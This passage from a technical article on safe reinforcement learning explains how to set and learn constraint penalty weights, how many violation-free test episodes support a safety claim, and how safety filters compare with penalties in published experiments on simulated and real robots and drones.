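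If an agent seems paralyzed, another training run can help show whether the penalty weight is unworkable or the agent got stuck early in training. The developer takes an agent trained without the penalty and continues training it with the penalty on. If it keeps doing the task and its violations fall to an acceptable level, the weight can work for a skilled agent. Tomilin and colleagues tried this with several safety methods. On a walking task, agents trained from scratch had been overly cautious, and the restarted agents made better use of the violations the limit allowed. On the reaching task, all but one of the methods exceeded the limit after the restart, so a restart can also leave unsafe behavior in place.

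### How many clean episodes a safety claim needs

An agent that finishes every test episode without a violation may still commit them occasionally. Suppose it commits a violation in a fraction p of all episodes. The chance that n independent episodes are all clean is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%. A higher rate would make such a clean record even less likely. For small p, the expression is close to e^(−p × n), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is

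p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 clean episodes, the agent could therefore still commit a violation in about 3 of every 1,000 episodes. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the same rule to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications.

For small numbers of episodes, the exact upper limit on the violation rate, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of episodes, all without a violation. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark built on industrial planning problems, averages results over ten episodes. That may be enough to compare average scores on its deterministic problems, where results hardly vary, but ten episodes without a violation are still consistent with a violation rate as high as 26%. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a target of one accident per billion episodes, which would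 take 3 billion accident-free episodes to confirm.

Each violation during testing raises the number of episodes needed. GS and colleagues use an exact method that also covers tests with failures. To show with 90% confidence that an agent fails in no more than 5% of episodes, a developer needs:

| Failures observed | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 2 | 105 |
| 3 | 132 |

The developer should fix the number of test episodes in advance. Adding episodes after each failure until the agent passes gives it several chances to pass and weakens the guarantee. Picking the agent with the fewest failures out of ten has a similar effect, because that agent may just have been lucky. It should be tested again on new episodes.

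The episodes must also be independent, so GS and colleagues start each one from a new random situation with new random disturbances. Replaying one street scene 1,000 times would mostly test that scene. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test, so they repeat the test with errors added to the agent's sensor readings and actions.

Finally, a clean record is only as reliable as the method used to detect violations. The delivery robot with no rear bump sensor would record no collisions while reversing, even if it hit people. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a report of zero events.

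### Why several seeds are needed as well

A developer who runs a thousand test episodes with one trained robot learns how safe that robot is, which is enough if they deploy exactly that robot and never retrain it. The tests can't show that the penalty weight is right, because training with the same weight and a different seed may produce a different policy.

The exact formula applies to training runs too. If all five of five seeds produce a safe agent, up to 45% of runs with the same weight could still produce an unsafe one. If all ten of ten seeds do, the figure falls to 26%. Testing each agent for more episodes would not lower either number.

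Tomilin and colleagues trained each method 20 times on eight tasks to measure how the number of random seeds affects the margin of error. With two seeds, the 95% margin of error was about 90% of the average final score. It fell to 40% with three seeds and 22% with five, and more seeds helped less after that. They used ten seeds for most of their results, whereas Ray and colleagues had used three.

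A narrow margin can be misleading when there are few seeds. On two of the tasks, the margin was smaller with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30% with 20 seeds, because in some runs the agent never learned anything useful. A developer should therefore look at each run as well as the average. If eight robots deliver every parcel and two never leave the depot, the average completion rate is 80%, the same as for ten robots that each fail one delivery in five.

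## Can the right weight be found by search or learned during training?

A developer with one penalty to set can often find a workable weight by trying several values. Roy and colleagues tried 343 combinations of weights for three penalties, and none worked. They then had the training program adjust the weights. This produced agents that followed up to five rules and still did their task, but only after the researchers made two changes to the standard method.

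### Three rules and 343 training runs

Roy and colleagues did this work at the games company Ubisoft, using the game character with rules about a marker, lava and energy. The character earned 1 point for reaching its goal, plus a small reward for getting closer. It could look away from the marker at most 10% of the time, be in lava at most 1% of the time, and be short of energy at most 1% of the time. Besides the searches with one and two rules described earlier, the researchers tried all three rules together, again with seven weights per rule.

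| Rules | Combinations of weights | Agents that obeyed and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Those with weights from 0.1 to 2 |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two successful pairs of weights were 0.1 with 2, and 0.25 with 1. Changing the 2 in the first pair to 1 was enough to produce an agent that broke a rule or did the task badly. Each combination was trained only once, for 3 million steps, so chance may have made some workable combinations fail, but it is a less convincing explanation for 343 failures in a row.

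Search gets harder with each added rule for two reasons. The number of combinations grows sevenfold, so five rules would need 16,807 runs. The penalties also add up, so each new rule leaves less room for the others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner earns 10 points per attempt and breaks each rule twice. It has a reason to try only if its weights add up to less than 5. Suppose also that each weight has to exceed 1.5 to stop the agent from breaking that rule on purpose. If a developer picks every weight at random between 0 and 10, the chance of a workable choice is:

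| Rules | Smallest total that stops every violation | Largest total that lets the beginner try | Workable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 5 | 35% |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 0.002% |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | none |

With three rules, only about one choice of weights in 48,000 works. Roy and colleagues accept that expert knowledge or a cleverer search can help somewhat. But with four rules in this example, no choice of weights works until the agent becomes more skilled, so even a cleverer search would fail before then.

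### Setting a limit and letting the weight follow

A designer may not know what a step in lava should cost, but can often say how much time in lava is acceptable. Roy and colleagues therefore let the designer set a permitted violation rate, d. The aim is then the highest task return among policies whose violation rate is at most d. For one rule, the program works with a single score:

score = task return − λ × (violation rate − d)

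λ (lambda) is the penalty weight, which mathematicians call a *Lagrange multiplier*. The program changes the policy to raise this score and changes λ to lower it. If the agent breaks the rule too often, the bracket is positive and a larger λ lowers the score. If the agent stays under the limit, the bracket is negative and a smaller λ lowers it. The program therefore moves λ in small steps:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (violation rate − d))

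η (eta) is the step size, and the maximum keeps λ from turning negative, which would reward violations. With several rules, the score subtracts one such term for each, and each λ follows its own violation rate. An extra rule adds one more number to adjust within the same run. A penalty curriculum also changes weights during training, but it follows a schedule or the agent's success at the task instead of a violation limit.

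In the delivery robot example, the limit is now 0.6 bumps per episode, and the starting weight and step size are both 1. We assume for now that the robot has time to learn the best route for each weight before the next update.

| Update | Weight before | Best route | Bumps per episode | Excess over 0.6 | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | Through the crowd | 2.0 | +1.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | Through the crowd | 2.0 | +1.4 | 3.8 |
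| 3 | 3.8 | Careful | 0.5 | −0.1 | 3.7 |

At a penalty weight of 2.4, the route through the crowd still scores higher than the careful route, 5.2 points to 4.8. At 3.8, the careful route scores higher, 4.1 to 2.4, so the robot switches to it. The threshold is about 2.7, but nobody had to work that out in advance.

The designer still has to choose a sensible limit. Roy and colleagues make this easier by counting each step as either a violation or not, so the violation rate is the share of steps on which the agent breaks the rule. A designer who wants the agent in lava at most 1% of the time can set the limit to 1%. With other measures of unsafe behaviour, researchers have first had to train an agent without limits to see what values are typical.

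### How five rules crowded out the task

A learned weight can grow without limit if the agent can't satisfy the rule it enforces. Roy and colleagues told an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and replaced the rule with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the weight had grown so large that the agent's predictions of future reward diverged, and its performance collapsed.

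Their remedy was to make all the weights share a total of 1. The program adjusts a number z for each rule and converts it into a weight:

weight of rule k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a) + the sum of exp(z) over all rules)

Here a is a constant for the task, and the task reward's share is what remains after the rules' shares. In the same experiment, the weights and prediction errors now stayed bounded.

Sharing a fixed total weight between the task and the rules creates a new problem when there are many rules. If a is 0 and five rules each have a z of 2, each rule gets a weight of about 0.195 and the task gets 0.026. The agent then has almost no reason to attempt the task.

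Something similar happened in Arena, the small test environment. The researchers added two rules to the original three: the agent could be off the ground at most 40% of the time and above a speed limit at most 1% of the time. The agent could learn to reach the goal under any one of the five rules. With all five at once, it obeyed them but failed completely at the task, because it settled into a trivial behaviour that it could hardly change without breaking a rule. The learned weights had the same effect as a fixed weight that is too high.

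Roy and colleagues then added a sixth requirement, that the agent reach its goal in at least 99% of episodes, and gave it its own learned weight. While the agent fell short, this weight rose, which made it worthwhile to violate some of the other requirements temporarily on the way to a better policy. By the end of training, the agent met the other five requirements and reached its goal.

In the best version, the program also used the success weight to strengthen the ordinary task reward whenever that weight was larger than the task's own share. The agent learned the task much faster as a result, because agents rarely arrive early in training and the task reward also gives points for getting closer. Each version trained for 10 million steps with five seeds, more than three times as long as the agents in the weight search, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

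The method also worked in OpenWorld, a larger environment with buildings, mountains, tunnels and pads that threw the agent into the air. The agent had four limits there and needed up to 50 million steps. The researchers lowered the required success rate to 80% but cut the time allowed in lava to a tenth of what it had been, or 0.1%. The agent met the limits and learned to reach its goals.

Learning the weights still required settings for update frequency and step size. In Arena, the program updated the weights every 2,000 steps with a step size of 0.03. In OpenWorld, it updated them at every step with a step size of 0.00005. In early experiments, very frequent updates based on a large store of experience made the weights overshoot badly, because much of that experience came from earlier versions of the policy.

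### Eight fixed weights on five simulated bodies

A fixed weight that suits one machine may not suit another, even under the same rule. In *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023) trained five simulated bodies to move while keeping the average torque per motor at or below 0.4, where 1 is the maximum. They tried eight weights, from 0.00001 to 100.

None of the weights tested was good for all five bodies. Weights of 0.00001 and 0.0001 gave high task rewards for the four-legged Ant (about 4,000) and for HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner (about 7,500). Swimmer, a jointed body in fluid, scored about 200 with a weight of 0.1. In general, weights up to 0.1 gave higher rewards but more excess torque, while weights of 1 or more reduced both torque and movement. Even a large weight didn't guarantee that the body would stay within the torque limit.

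Part of that failure probably comes from the training method, which keeps a population of policies and breeds new ones from those with the highest task reward, regardless of torque. A separate learner is penalized for torque, but it trains on the experience of the whole population. With large weights on HalfCheetah, the excess torque fell quickly at first, then rose again between 100,000 and 500,000 steps as the learner's memory filled with experience from policies that were not penalized for torque. The same weights might have worked better in ordinary training.

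The comparison also included a weight learned by *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, a method Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor published in 2019. As Hu and colleagues describe it, the method subtracts λ points per unit of violation and updates λ more slowly than the policy. The slower updates give the policy time to adapt before the penalty changes again.

They had to reimplement the method because the original code wasn't available. Their reimplementation met the torque limit only on Ant, where an agent with no penalty also met it. Their new method, which uses learned weights and also takes torque into account when it ranks the population, met the limit on Ant, Swimmer and the one-legged Hopper. No method in the main comparison met it on HalfCheetah or the two-legged Walker2d.

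The weight in their version of Tessler's method may have increased too slowly. It started at 0.001, with a step size of 0.00001. The excess torque could not exceed 0.6, so each update added at most 0.000006, and reaching even 0.1 would take more than 16,000 updates. These results are therefore weak evidence against learned weights in general, and they do not replace Tessler and colleagues' own experiments.

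### When the weight reacts too late

After three updates, the delivery robot's penalty weight is 3.7. The careful route is slightly under the limit, so the weight then falls by 0.1 per update. After 11 more updates it reaches 2.6, and the robot goes back through the crowd. Two bumps then raise the weight to 4.0, well above the 2.7 needed. The robot takes the careful route for 14 updates, until the weight is back at 2.6 and the cycle repeats.

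Over one cycle of 15 updates, the robot averages exactly 0.6 bumps per episode:

(1 × 2 + 14 × 0.5) / 15 = 0.6

The limit therefore holds on average, although no single version of the robot has a rate of 0.6. A developer who stops training at the wrong moment gets a robot that bumps into people twice per delivery.

A policy that randomly takes the crowded route in one episode out of 15 would meet the limit exactly. Roy and colleagues point out that problems with limits may need such random policies, whereas problems without limits always have a best policy that makes no random choices. But the update rule alone may keep switching between the two routes instead of settling on the mixture.

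Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, make a similar objection to proofs about the average of all the policies in a training run. Safe policies can offset unsafe ones in that average, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the last policy is safe. Developers also can't normally average the policies into one, because averaging the parameters of several neural networks doesn't produce a network with their average behaviour.

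Real policies also take time to change, which makes the overshoot worse. If the robot keeps going through the crowd for six more updates after the penalty weight reaches 3.8, the weight climbs to 12.2, and even the careful route loses more points than it earns. When the robot adapts, its best choice is to stay at the depot. The weight then falls by 0.6 per update until deliveries are worthwhile again, so a single training run can alternate between reckless driving and no deliveries at all.

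One remedy comes from control engineering. The basic rule responds only to the accumulated excess, much as a thermostat would if it considered only how cold the room had been so far. A *PID controller* (for proportional, integral and derivative) adds two terms:

weight = K_P × current excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in excess

The designer now has to tune three K's, which set the strength of each term. Neither the weight nor the last term can go below 0. With a K_P of 1, the delivery robot's weight would have reached 3.8 after the first update instead of the second, because the current excess of 1.4 would count immediately. The extra points would also disappear as soon as the robot became careful, so it would return to the crowd sooner.

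### Adjusting an agent's caution about its own predictions

The same feedback can control something other than the penalty for violations. Some agents learn a model of their surroundings and use it to predict the result of an action before trying it. If the model is wrong, a plan that looks safe may not be. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a margin for uncertainty to the predicted safety cost. The agent may use a plan only if

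predicted cost + κ × uncertainty ≤ limit

After each episode, the program compares the real cost with the limit and updates κ (kappa):

new κ = max(0, κ + step size × (real cost − limit))

Suppose the limit is 10, and a plan has a predicted cost of 8 and an uncertainty of 3. With κ = 0.5, the total is 9.5 and the agent may use the plan. If the real cost turns out to be 12 and the step size is 0.1, κ rises to 0.7. The agent would now reject a similar plan, because its total would be 10.1. κ makes the agent avoid actions whose results it can't predict well, whereas an ordinary penalty weight changes how many points the agent loses for a violation.

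The first test of the method, CAP, used 100 randomly generated maps of 64 squares. CAP came close to the best possible return without producing an unsafe policy during training. With κ fixed at 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, the agents met the limit on average, but their returns were lower and they still produced unsafe policies on some maps, because the same margin was too small for some maps and too large for others.

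The researchers compared CAP with an agent that had an ordinary learned penalty weight on two harder tasks. The first gave HalfCheetah a speed limit, and the second didn't allow a simulated racing car to skid at all. CAP trained for 100,000 steps on the first task and 200,000 on the second, while the other agent trained for a million steps on each. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps.

| Task and method | Return | Cost | Limit | Unsafe episodes in training |
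|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, CAP | 1,456 | 144.3 | 152 | 1.7 of 100 |
| HalfCheetah, learned weight | 1,437 | 150.7 | 152 | 108 of 1,000 |
| Racing car, CAP | 21.7 | 0.4 | 0 | 93 of 200 |
| Racing car, learned weight | −3.2 | 0.0 | 0 | 101 of 1,000 |

On HalfCheetah, CAP got about the same return from a tenth of the experience, with a much lower share of unsafe episodes. CAP also learns a model and plans with it, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of adjusting κ. The runs with a fixed κ are a better test of that effect. On both tasks, values of 0 and 0.1 often led to violations, while 10 largely prevented the agent from learning the task.

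The racing car with the learned weight did worse than a car that acted at random, which scored 3.9. All the unsafe episodes of the car with the learned weight came in the first 200 episodes, so it had probably almost stopped driving. This may be because the limit was zero. An agent can't have fewer than zero skids, so the excess over the limit is never negative and the weight can rise but never fall. κ can't fall under its update rule either, but the uncertainty it multiplies should shrink as the model improves. CAP's agent kept driving, although it still skidded slightly at the end.

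### Why some penalties never quite enforce a limit

A designer can also keep the penalty weight fixed and subtract points only for the excess over a limit. The shape of this penalty determines whether it enforces the limit exactly.

Suppose an agent can gain 4 points of task reward for every unit by which it exceeds its limit, and call the excess x. With a squared penalty, its net gain is

4x − ρ × x²

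where ρ (rho) is the fixed weight. This is highest at x = 2/ρ, which is above 0 for any finite ρ. With a linear penalty, the net gain is

4x − ρ × x

If ρ is above 4, any excess loses points, so the best choice is x = 0.

| ρ | Best excess with squared penalty | Best excess with linear penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | As much as possible |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0 |

The squared penalty always leaves some excess because it is almost flat near the limit, so a very small violation loses hardly any points while each unit of excess still earns 4. A larger ρ makes the remaining excess smaller, but no finite ρ removes it entirely. The linear penalty is called an *exact* penalty because a large enough finite weight does remove it.

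Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, explain that smooth penalties such as the squared one generally have this weakness, and that only certain penalties with a sharp corner at the limit avoid it, under further conditions. But the corner makes the force of the penalty jump from zero to full strength as the agent crosses the limit. The designer must also set ρ to at least the reward gained per unit of excess, which is the number that was unknown to begin with. Setting ρ far too high makes the learning signal noisy.

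A squared penalty can still be good enough. Wolf and colleagues use one to train agents to explore as widely as possible within limits. They prove that the final policy comes within a chosen tolerance of the limit on average, and their theory guides the choice of weight for that tolerance.

Combining the squared penalty with a learned weight removes the remaining excess. If λ has reached 4, the net gain in the example is

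4x − 4x − ρ × x²

which is highest at x = 0 for any positive ρ. The learned weight cancels the reward for exceeding the limit, and the squared term only has to bring back an agent that has strayed.

### Stronger corrections where the policy responds weakly

CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimization) uses this combination. It also takes account of how strongly violations respond to a change in the policy near the limit. If they respond strongly, a small step brings the agent back within the limit, and a large one could make it far too cautious. The agent needs a larger step if they respond weakly.

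While the agent is over the limit, CSPO raises the penalty weight to

effective weight = λ + α × excess / slope²

α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the excess one correction should remove. With an excess of 10, an α of 0.3 and a λ of 2, the weight rises to 5 if the slope is 1 and to only 2.12 if the slope is 5. The extra weight moves the policy by 3 units in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Multiplied by the slope, both steps reduce the excess by 3, or 30%. This ideal result ignores the pull of the task reward and the small steps that real training takes.

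The extra weight takes effect as soon as the agent exceeds the limit, even before λ has grown. It disappears when the agent is back under the limit, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

Belouadah and colleagues trained agents on nine tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds per task. The table compares CSPO with the basic learned weight and the PID version on four of the tasks. Each entry gives the return, the cost and the average number of epochs (20,000 training steps each) taken to get back under the limit after exceeding it.

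| Task | Basic learned weight | PID | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 3,134; 24.3; 14.0 | 3,190; 25.3; 8.9 | 3,232; 24.5; 5.2 |
| HalfCheetah, speed limit | 1,841; 24.6; 26.3 | 2,798; 24.2; 9.3 | 2,008; 15.5; 8.2 |
| Reach goals past hazards | 21.8; 22.0; 7.1 | 6.4; 25.1; 6.5 | 23.8; 23.7; 3.1 |
| Press buttons past hazards | 9.1; 24.1; 5.1 | 1.4; 24.0; 5.0 | 10.2; 24.4; 3.7 |

On HalfCheetah, the basic learned weight took an average of 26 epochs, or more than half a million steps, to correct a violation. CSPO recovered faster than both the basic and PID versions on all four tasks, but on HalfCheetah it earned a much lower return than the PID version. Its cost there was only 15.5, so it sped much less than the limit allowed. The PID version did badly on the two navigation tasks, so its settings may have suited running better than steering.

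Faster recovery didn't always mean fewer violations. While learning to meet the limit on the button task, agents trained with CSPO averaged 104 violations per training run, compared with 83 for the basic learned weight. On Ant, both methods averaged about 122.

Another method, which combines a learned weight with a squared penalty but ignores the slope, recovered faster than CSPO on three running tasks. On HalfCheetah, it recovered in 3.2 epochs, compared with 8.2 for CSPO. Belouadah and colleagues attribute CSPO's slower recoveries to its being designed to be more cautious where the slope is steep. Their measurements fit this explanation, since CSPO took an average of 7.5 epochs to recover on HalfCheetah where the slope was steep and 4.2 where it was flat.

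CSPO still requires the designer to choose some numbers, such as α. The researchers set α to 0.85 for running tasks, where they expected sudden, large violations, and to 0.3 for navigation. They also tried an automatic rule that sets α to the excess divided by the limit, capped at 1. With a limit of 25, an excess of 5 would give an α of 0.2. The automatic rule was about as safe as the chosen values but didn't consistently earn more reward.

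The starting value of λ also mattered. Values from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar final results, but 0.1 made the agents overly cautious, and they kept using less than their full safety budget. The basic learned weight was more sensitive to the starting value.

CSPO also needs a good estimate of the slope, which Belouadah and colleagues warn can become noisy when violations are sparse or appear abruptly. A driving agent that almost never crashes gives the program few crashes from which to estimate the violation rate or the slope, so rare accidents remain a problem even when the weight is learned.

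## Do learned weights and hard limits beat a fixed penalty in direct comparisons?

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) compares hard limits, a learned weight and a large fixed penalty on two simulated machines. The hard limits were *safety filters*, which change an agent's action before the machine carries it out if the action would break a limit. The best filter was completely safe and followed its route more closely than any other safe method. The learned weight did badly. The fixed penalty was much safer than the learned weight and more accurate than some of the filters.

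### Two routes that leave the safe area

The first machine, a car, must follow a wavy line for 20 seconds at 5 metres per second. The line swings 2.5 metres to either side of the lane's centre, but the car breaks a limit if it is more than 1.8 metres from the centre or turns more than 60 degrees from the lane's direction, so the line is outside the permitted area almost half the time. The second machine, a drone, must fly a vertical loop and flip over at the top. The loop reaches 3.5 metres, but the drone must stay below a ceiling at 3 metres.

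Yun and colleagues deliberately chose routes where the agent can get the full task reward only by breaking a limit. On most other routes, a skilled agent can do the whole task within the limits, so many penalty weights would look adequate. On the chosen routes, an agent that keeps well away from the limit loses accuracy, and one that stays close to it may cross it by mistake.

The car's reward function shows how strong the conflict is. The largest deduction for poor tracking is

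50 × (sideways error / 1.8)²

points per step. When the line is 2.5 metres out and the car stays at 1.8, the error is 0.7 metres and the car loses 7.6 points. With a penalty of 1 point per unsafe step, it gains 7.6 points by leaving the lane and loses 1, so the penalty is underpriced. With a penalty of 1,000 points, leaving the lane never pays.

The conflict is less clear for the drone. If it stays half a metre below the top of the loop, it loses only 0.5 points per step for the height error, which is less than a 1-point penalty. But it also loses 4 times the square of its velocity error in metres per second, and a flattened loop requires different velocities. A penalty of 1 might therefore deter some ways of crossing the ceiling but not others.

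### Penalties, a learned weight and filters compared

Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and tested every trained agent in 1,000 episodes. An episode counted as safe only if the agent never broke a limit. They compared these methods:

- **Fixed penalty.** The agent loses 1 or 1,000 points for every step outside the safe area.
- **Learned weight.** The program adjusts the penalty during training, with a permitted violation rate of zero.
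- **CPO** (constrained policy optimization). The program chooses each policy update so that the expected violations stay within the limit.
- **CBF-RL.** A filter uses a formula, called a control barrier function, that restricts how fast the machine may approach the limit.
- **MPS** (model predictive shielding). A filter accepts an action if a backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards, and otherwise switches to the backup.
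- **PS2-RL.** The researchers' own filter also relies on a backup manoeuvre, but it adjusts the agent's action as little as possible. They tested it with a hand-designed backup and with a learned one.

The errors in the table are root-mean-square distances from the route, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Car: safe episodes | Car: sideways error | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error |
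|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Learned weight | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| MPS | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

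By calculation, a car that followed the line wherever it could and drove along the edge of the permitted area the rest of the time would have an error of about 0.35 metres. A car that ignored the line and drove straight down the middle would have an error of 1.77 metres. The car with the 1,000-point penalty had an error of 1.11 metres, so it was still doing part of the task. But PS2-RL reached 0.53 metres without a violation, so the car with the penalty gave up more accuracy than safety required.

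The drone with the 1,000-point penalty crossed the ceiling in roughly 10 of 10,000 episodes, and by no more than 4 millimetres.

The learned weight produced very uneven results. On both tasks, at least one of the ten seeds led to an agent that broke a limit in every test episode, although other seeds did much better. This car drove recklessly, perhaps because the weight had not risen far enough by the end of training, whereas the simulated racing car that also had a learned weight and a limit of zero almost stopped driving. These results are evidence against one version of the method with a very strict limit, and a more lenient limit might have suited it better.

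### How the filter keeps a way back open

A filter has to intervene before the machine gets into an irrecoverable situation. Suppose the car is 1.6 metres from the centre and heading outwards at an angle of 20 degrees. At its maximum turning rate, it needs 0.35 seconds to straighten up and drifts about 0.3 metres in that time, so it will cross the limit at 1.8 metres whatever it does. PS2-RL prevents this in four steps:

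1. **Choose a region to return to.** The designers define a small region around a calm state and prove that a simple controller can keep the machine there indefinitely. For the car, the calm state is driving straight down the middle at 5 metres per second. For the drone, it is hovering at 2 metres.
2. **Train a backup manoeuvre.** A separate policy learns to bring the machine into that region. It earns 1 point for arriving, and for the car the point shrinks by 8% with every step it takes. Arriving after 10 steps is worth 0.43 points and after 20 steps 0.19. If the machine leaves the safe area, the attempt ends with 0 points.
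3. **Test whether the backup would work.** A situation is recoverable if the backup brings the machine into the region within 1 second for the car, or 2 seconds for the drone, without breaking a limit. The program does not need a complete map of these situations, because it can simulate the backup from wherever the machine is.
4. **Correct the action.** The main policy proposes an action 20 times per second for the car and 50 times for the drone. The program calculates how the action would change the simulated backup. If the action would use up the remaining safety margin too quickly, the program replaces it with the closest action that keeps the backup available. Such an action always exists, since the machine can start the backup itself.

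The main policy trains with these corrections switched on and receives no safety penalty. The backup policy doesn't need a penalty weight either, because its only task is to keep the machine safe.

The quality of the backup determines how cautious the filter is. With a learned backup instead of a hand-designed one, the car could recover from 33% of the situations inside the safe area, up from 23%, and its sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. The drone's share of recoverable situations rose from 60% to 84%, and from 36% to 69% near the ceiling, where it mattered most. The limits, reward and training settings stayed the same, so this is good evidence that a weak backup makes an agent too cautious, much as a heavy penalty does.

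The filter also handled several limits at once. When Yun and colleagues added a wall on either side of the drone, it remained safe in every episode over ten seeds, although its position error rose from 0.59 to 0.74 metres. Fixed penalties for three rules were not as successful with the game character described earlier. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but limits in a filter have the advantage that, unlike penalties, they don't add up to a total that can exceed the reward for the task.

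### What the guarantee assumes

Yun and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the machine within its limits whatever the main policy proposes, even if that policy is untrained. This is a stronger claim than a test record without failures, such as the car's ten safe training runs out of ten with the 1,000-point penalty.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The program has an accurate model of how the machine moves, and there are no random disturbances.
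- The program knows where the machine is and where the limits are.
- The machine starts in a recoverable situation.
- The program makes its corrections often enough that the machine cannot break a limit between two of them.

The experiments met all these conditions because the researchers wrote the equations that governed the simulated machines. For future work, they list uncertain movement, limits that depend on camera images, and tests on real hardware.

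Other filters have failed when such conditions didn't hold exactly. MPS let the car leave the safe area in 2.2% of episodes, once by 0.67 metres. Yun and colleagues suspect that MPS switched back and forth too abruptly at the edge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) tested a filter on a simulated point robot, using a model that gave the robot half its true mass. When the filter counted only actual violations as dangerous, violations accumulated during training and the policy got worse. When it also treated positions near the limit as partly dangerous, there were far fewer violations. An extra margin can compensate for some errors in the model, but it also keeps the robot further from the limit.

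### Adding a filter before or after training

A developer can train an agent with ordinary penalties and add a safety filter afterwards, or use the filter from the start of training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared the two approaches on a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small drone. The drone had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the area it was allowed to use. The filter searched 20 steps ahead for a series of actions that would end in a state where the drone could stay safe.

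One group of agents trained without the filter and lost a fixed number of points for each step that broke a limit. The other trained with the filter and lost points whenever it corrected them:

reward = task reward − α × (size of the correction)²

α is the weight of this correction penalty. The task reward was at most 1 point per step, or 250 per episode. The table shows the average return before penalties, over five seeds and 100 starting positions.

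| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Unsafe steps in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% |
| Violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% |
| Violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% |
| Violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% |
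| Filter, α = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% |

With the filter on, no agent broke a limit in the final test. The best agent trained with the filter scored less than 2% higher than the best one trained with an ordinary penalty. That gap is much smaller than the standard deviation of about 14 points within each group, so this sweep is little evidence that training with the filter improves the final return over a well-chosen penalty.

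The larger difference was in the number of violations during training. Agents without the filter broke a limit in at least two thirds of their training steps, compared with about 0.2% for agents with it. The remaining violations occurred because Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues had softened the limits slightly so that the filter could always find a solution. An agent training on a real drone without the filter could destroy it.

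Violation penalties above 1 prevented training from converging. An agent could earn at most 1 point per step, so a higher penalty made every unsafe step a net loss, and most steps early in training were unsafe. This fits the upper threshold for a beginner, although training can also fail to converge without the agent becoming paralyzed.

The correction penalty also needs tuning, but a poor choice did less harm. The worst of the four values of α lowered the return by about 12 points, and the drone stayed within its limits regardless.

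The pattern was similar on a real drone, where the maximum return was 375. The agent trained with a violation penalty of 1 scored 311.7, and those trained with the filter scored between 305.5 and 316.1, depending on α. Each score is an average of five flights. The researchers set the filter to allow for errors of up to 0.052 in their model of the drone's movements, although the largest error they had measured was 0.127, because accounting for a few extreme measurements would have made the filter more cautious. Its guarantee therefore didn't cover every error they had measured.

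### When the filter is removed

All the agents in this comparison broke limits when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues switched the filter off. Higher penalties of either kind led to fewer violations, but none of the tested values eliminated them.

Some agents also could not fly the route without the filter. The agent with α = 0.1 scored 212.6 with the filter and 11.2 without it. It had learned to rely on the filter to correct its mistakes, because the correction penalty was too small to discourage this. At α = 10, removing the filter did not change the average return. The correction penalty can therefore also be set too low, and the problem appears only when the filter is removed.

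Yun and colleagues found the same dependence in their own method. When they turned off the filter for their most accurate drone policy, the drone crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 test episodes. At its highest point, it was on average 0.49 metres above the ceiling, almost exactly as far as the loop itself extends. The policy had not learned to avoid the ceiling because it trained without a safety penalty and the filter always kept the drone below it.

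They also added the filter to a policy that had trained without it. This drone stayed below the ceiling in every episode, but the policy trained with the filter had 41% to 45% smaller errors. An agent that trains with the filter can learn the best route under the filter's corrections, whereas one that trains without it keeps trying to fly a loop that the filter blocks.

### Penalizing the agent for being stopped

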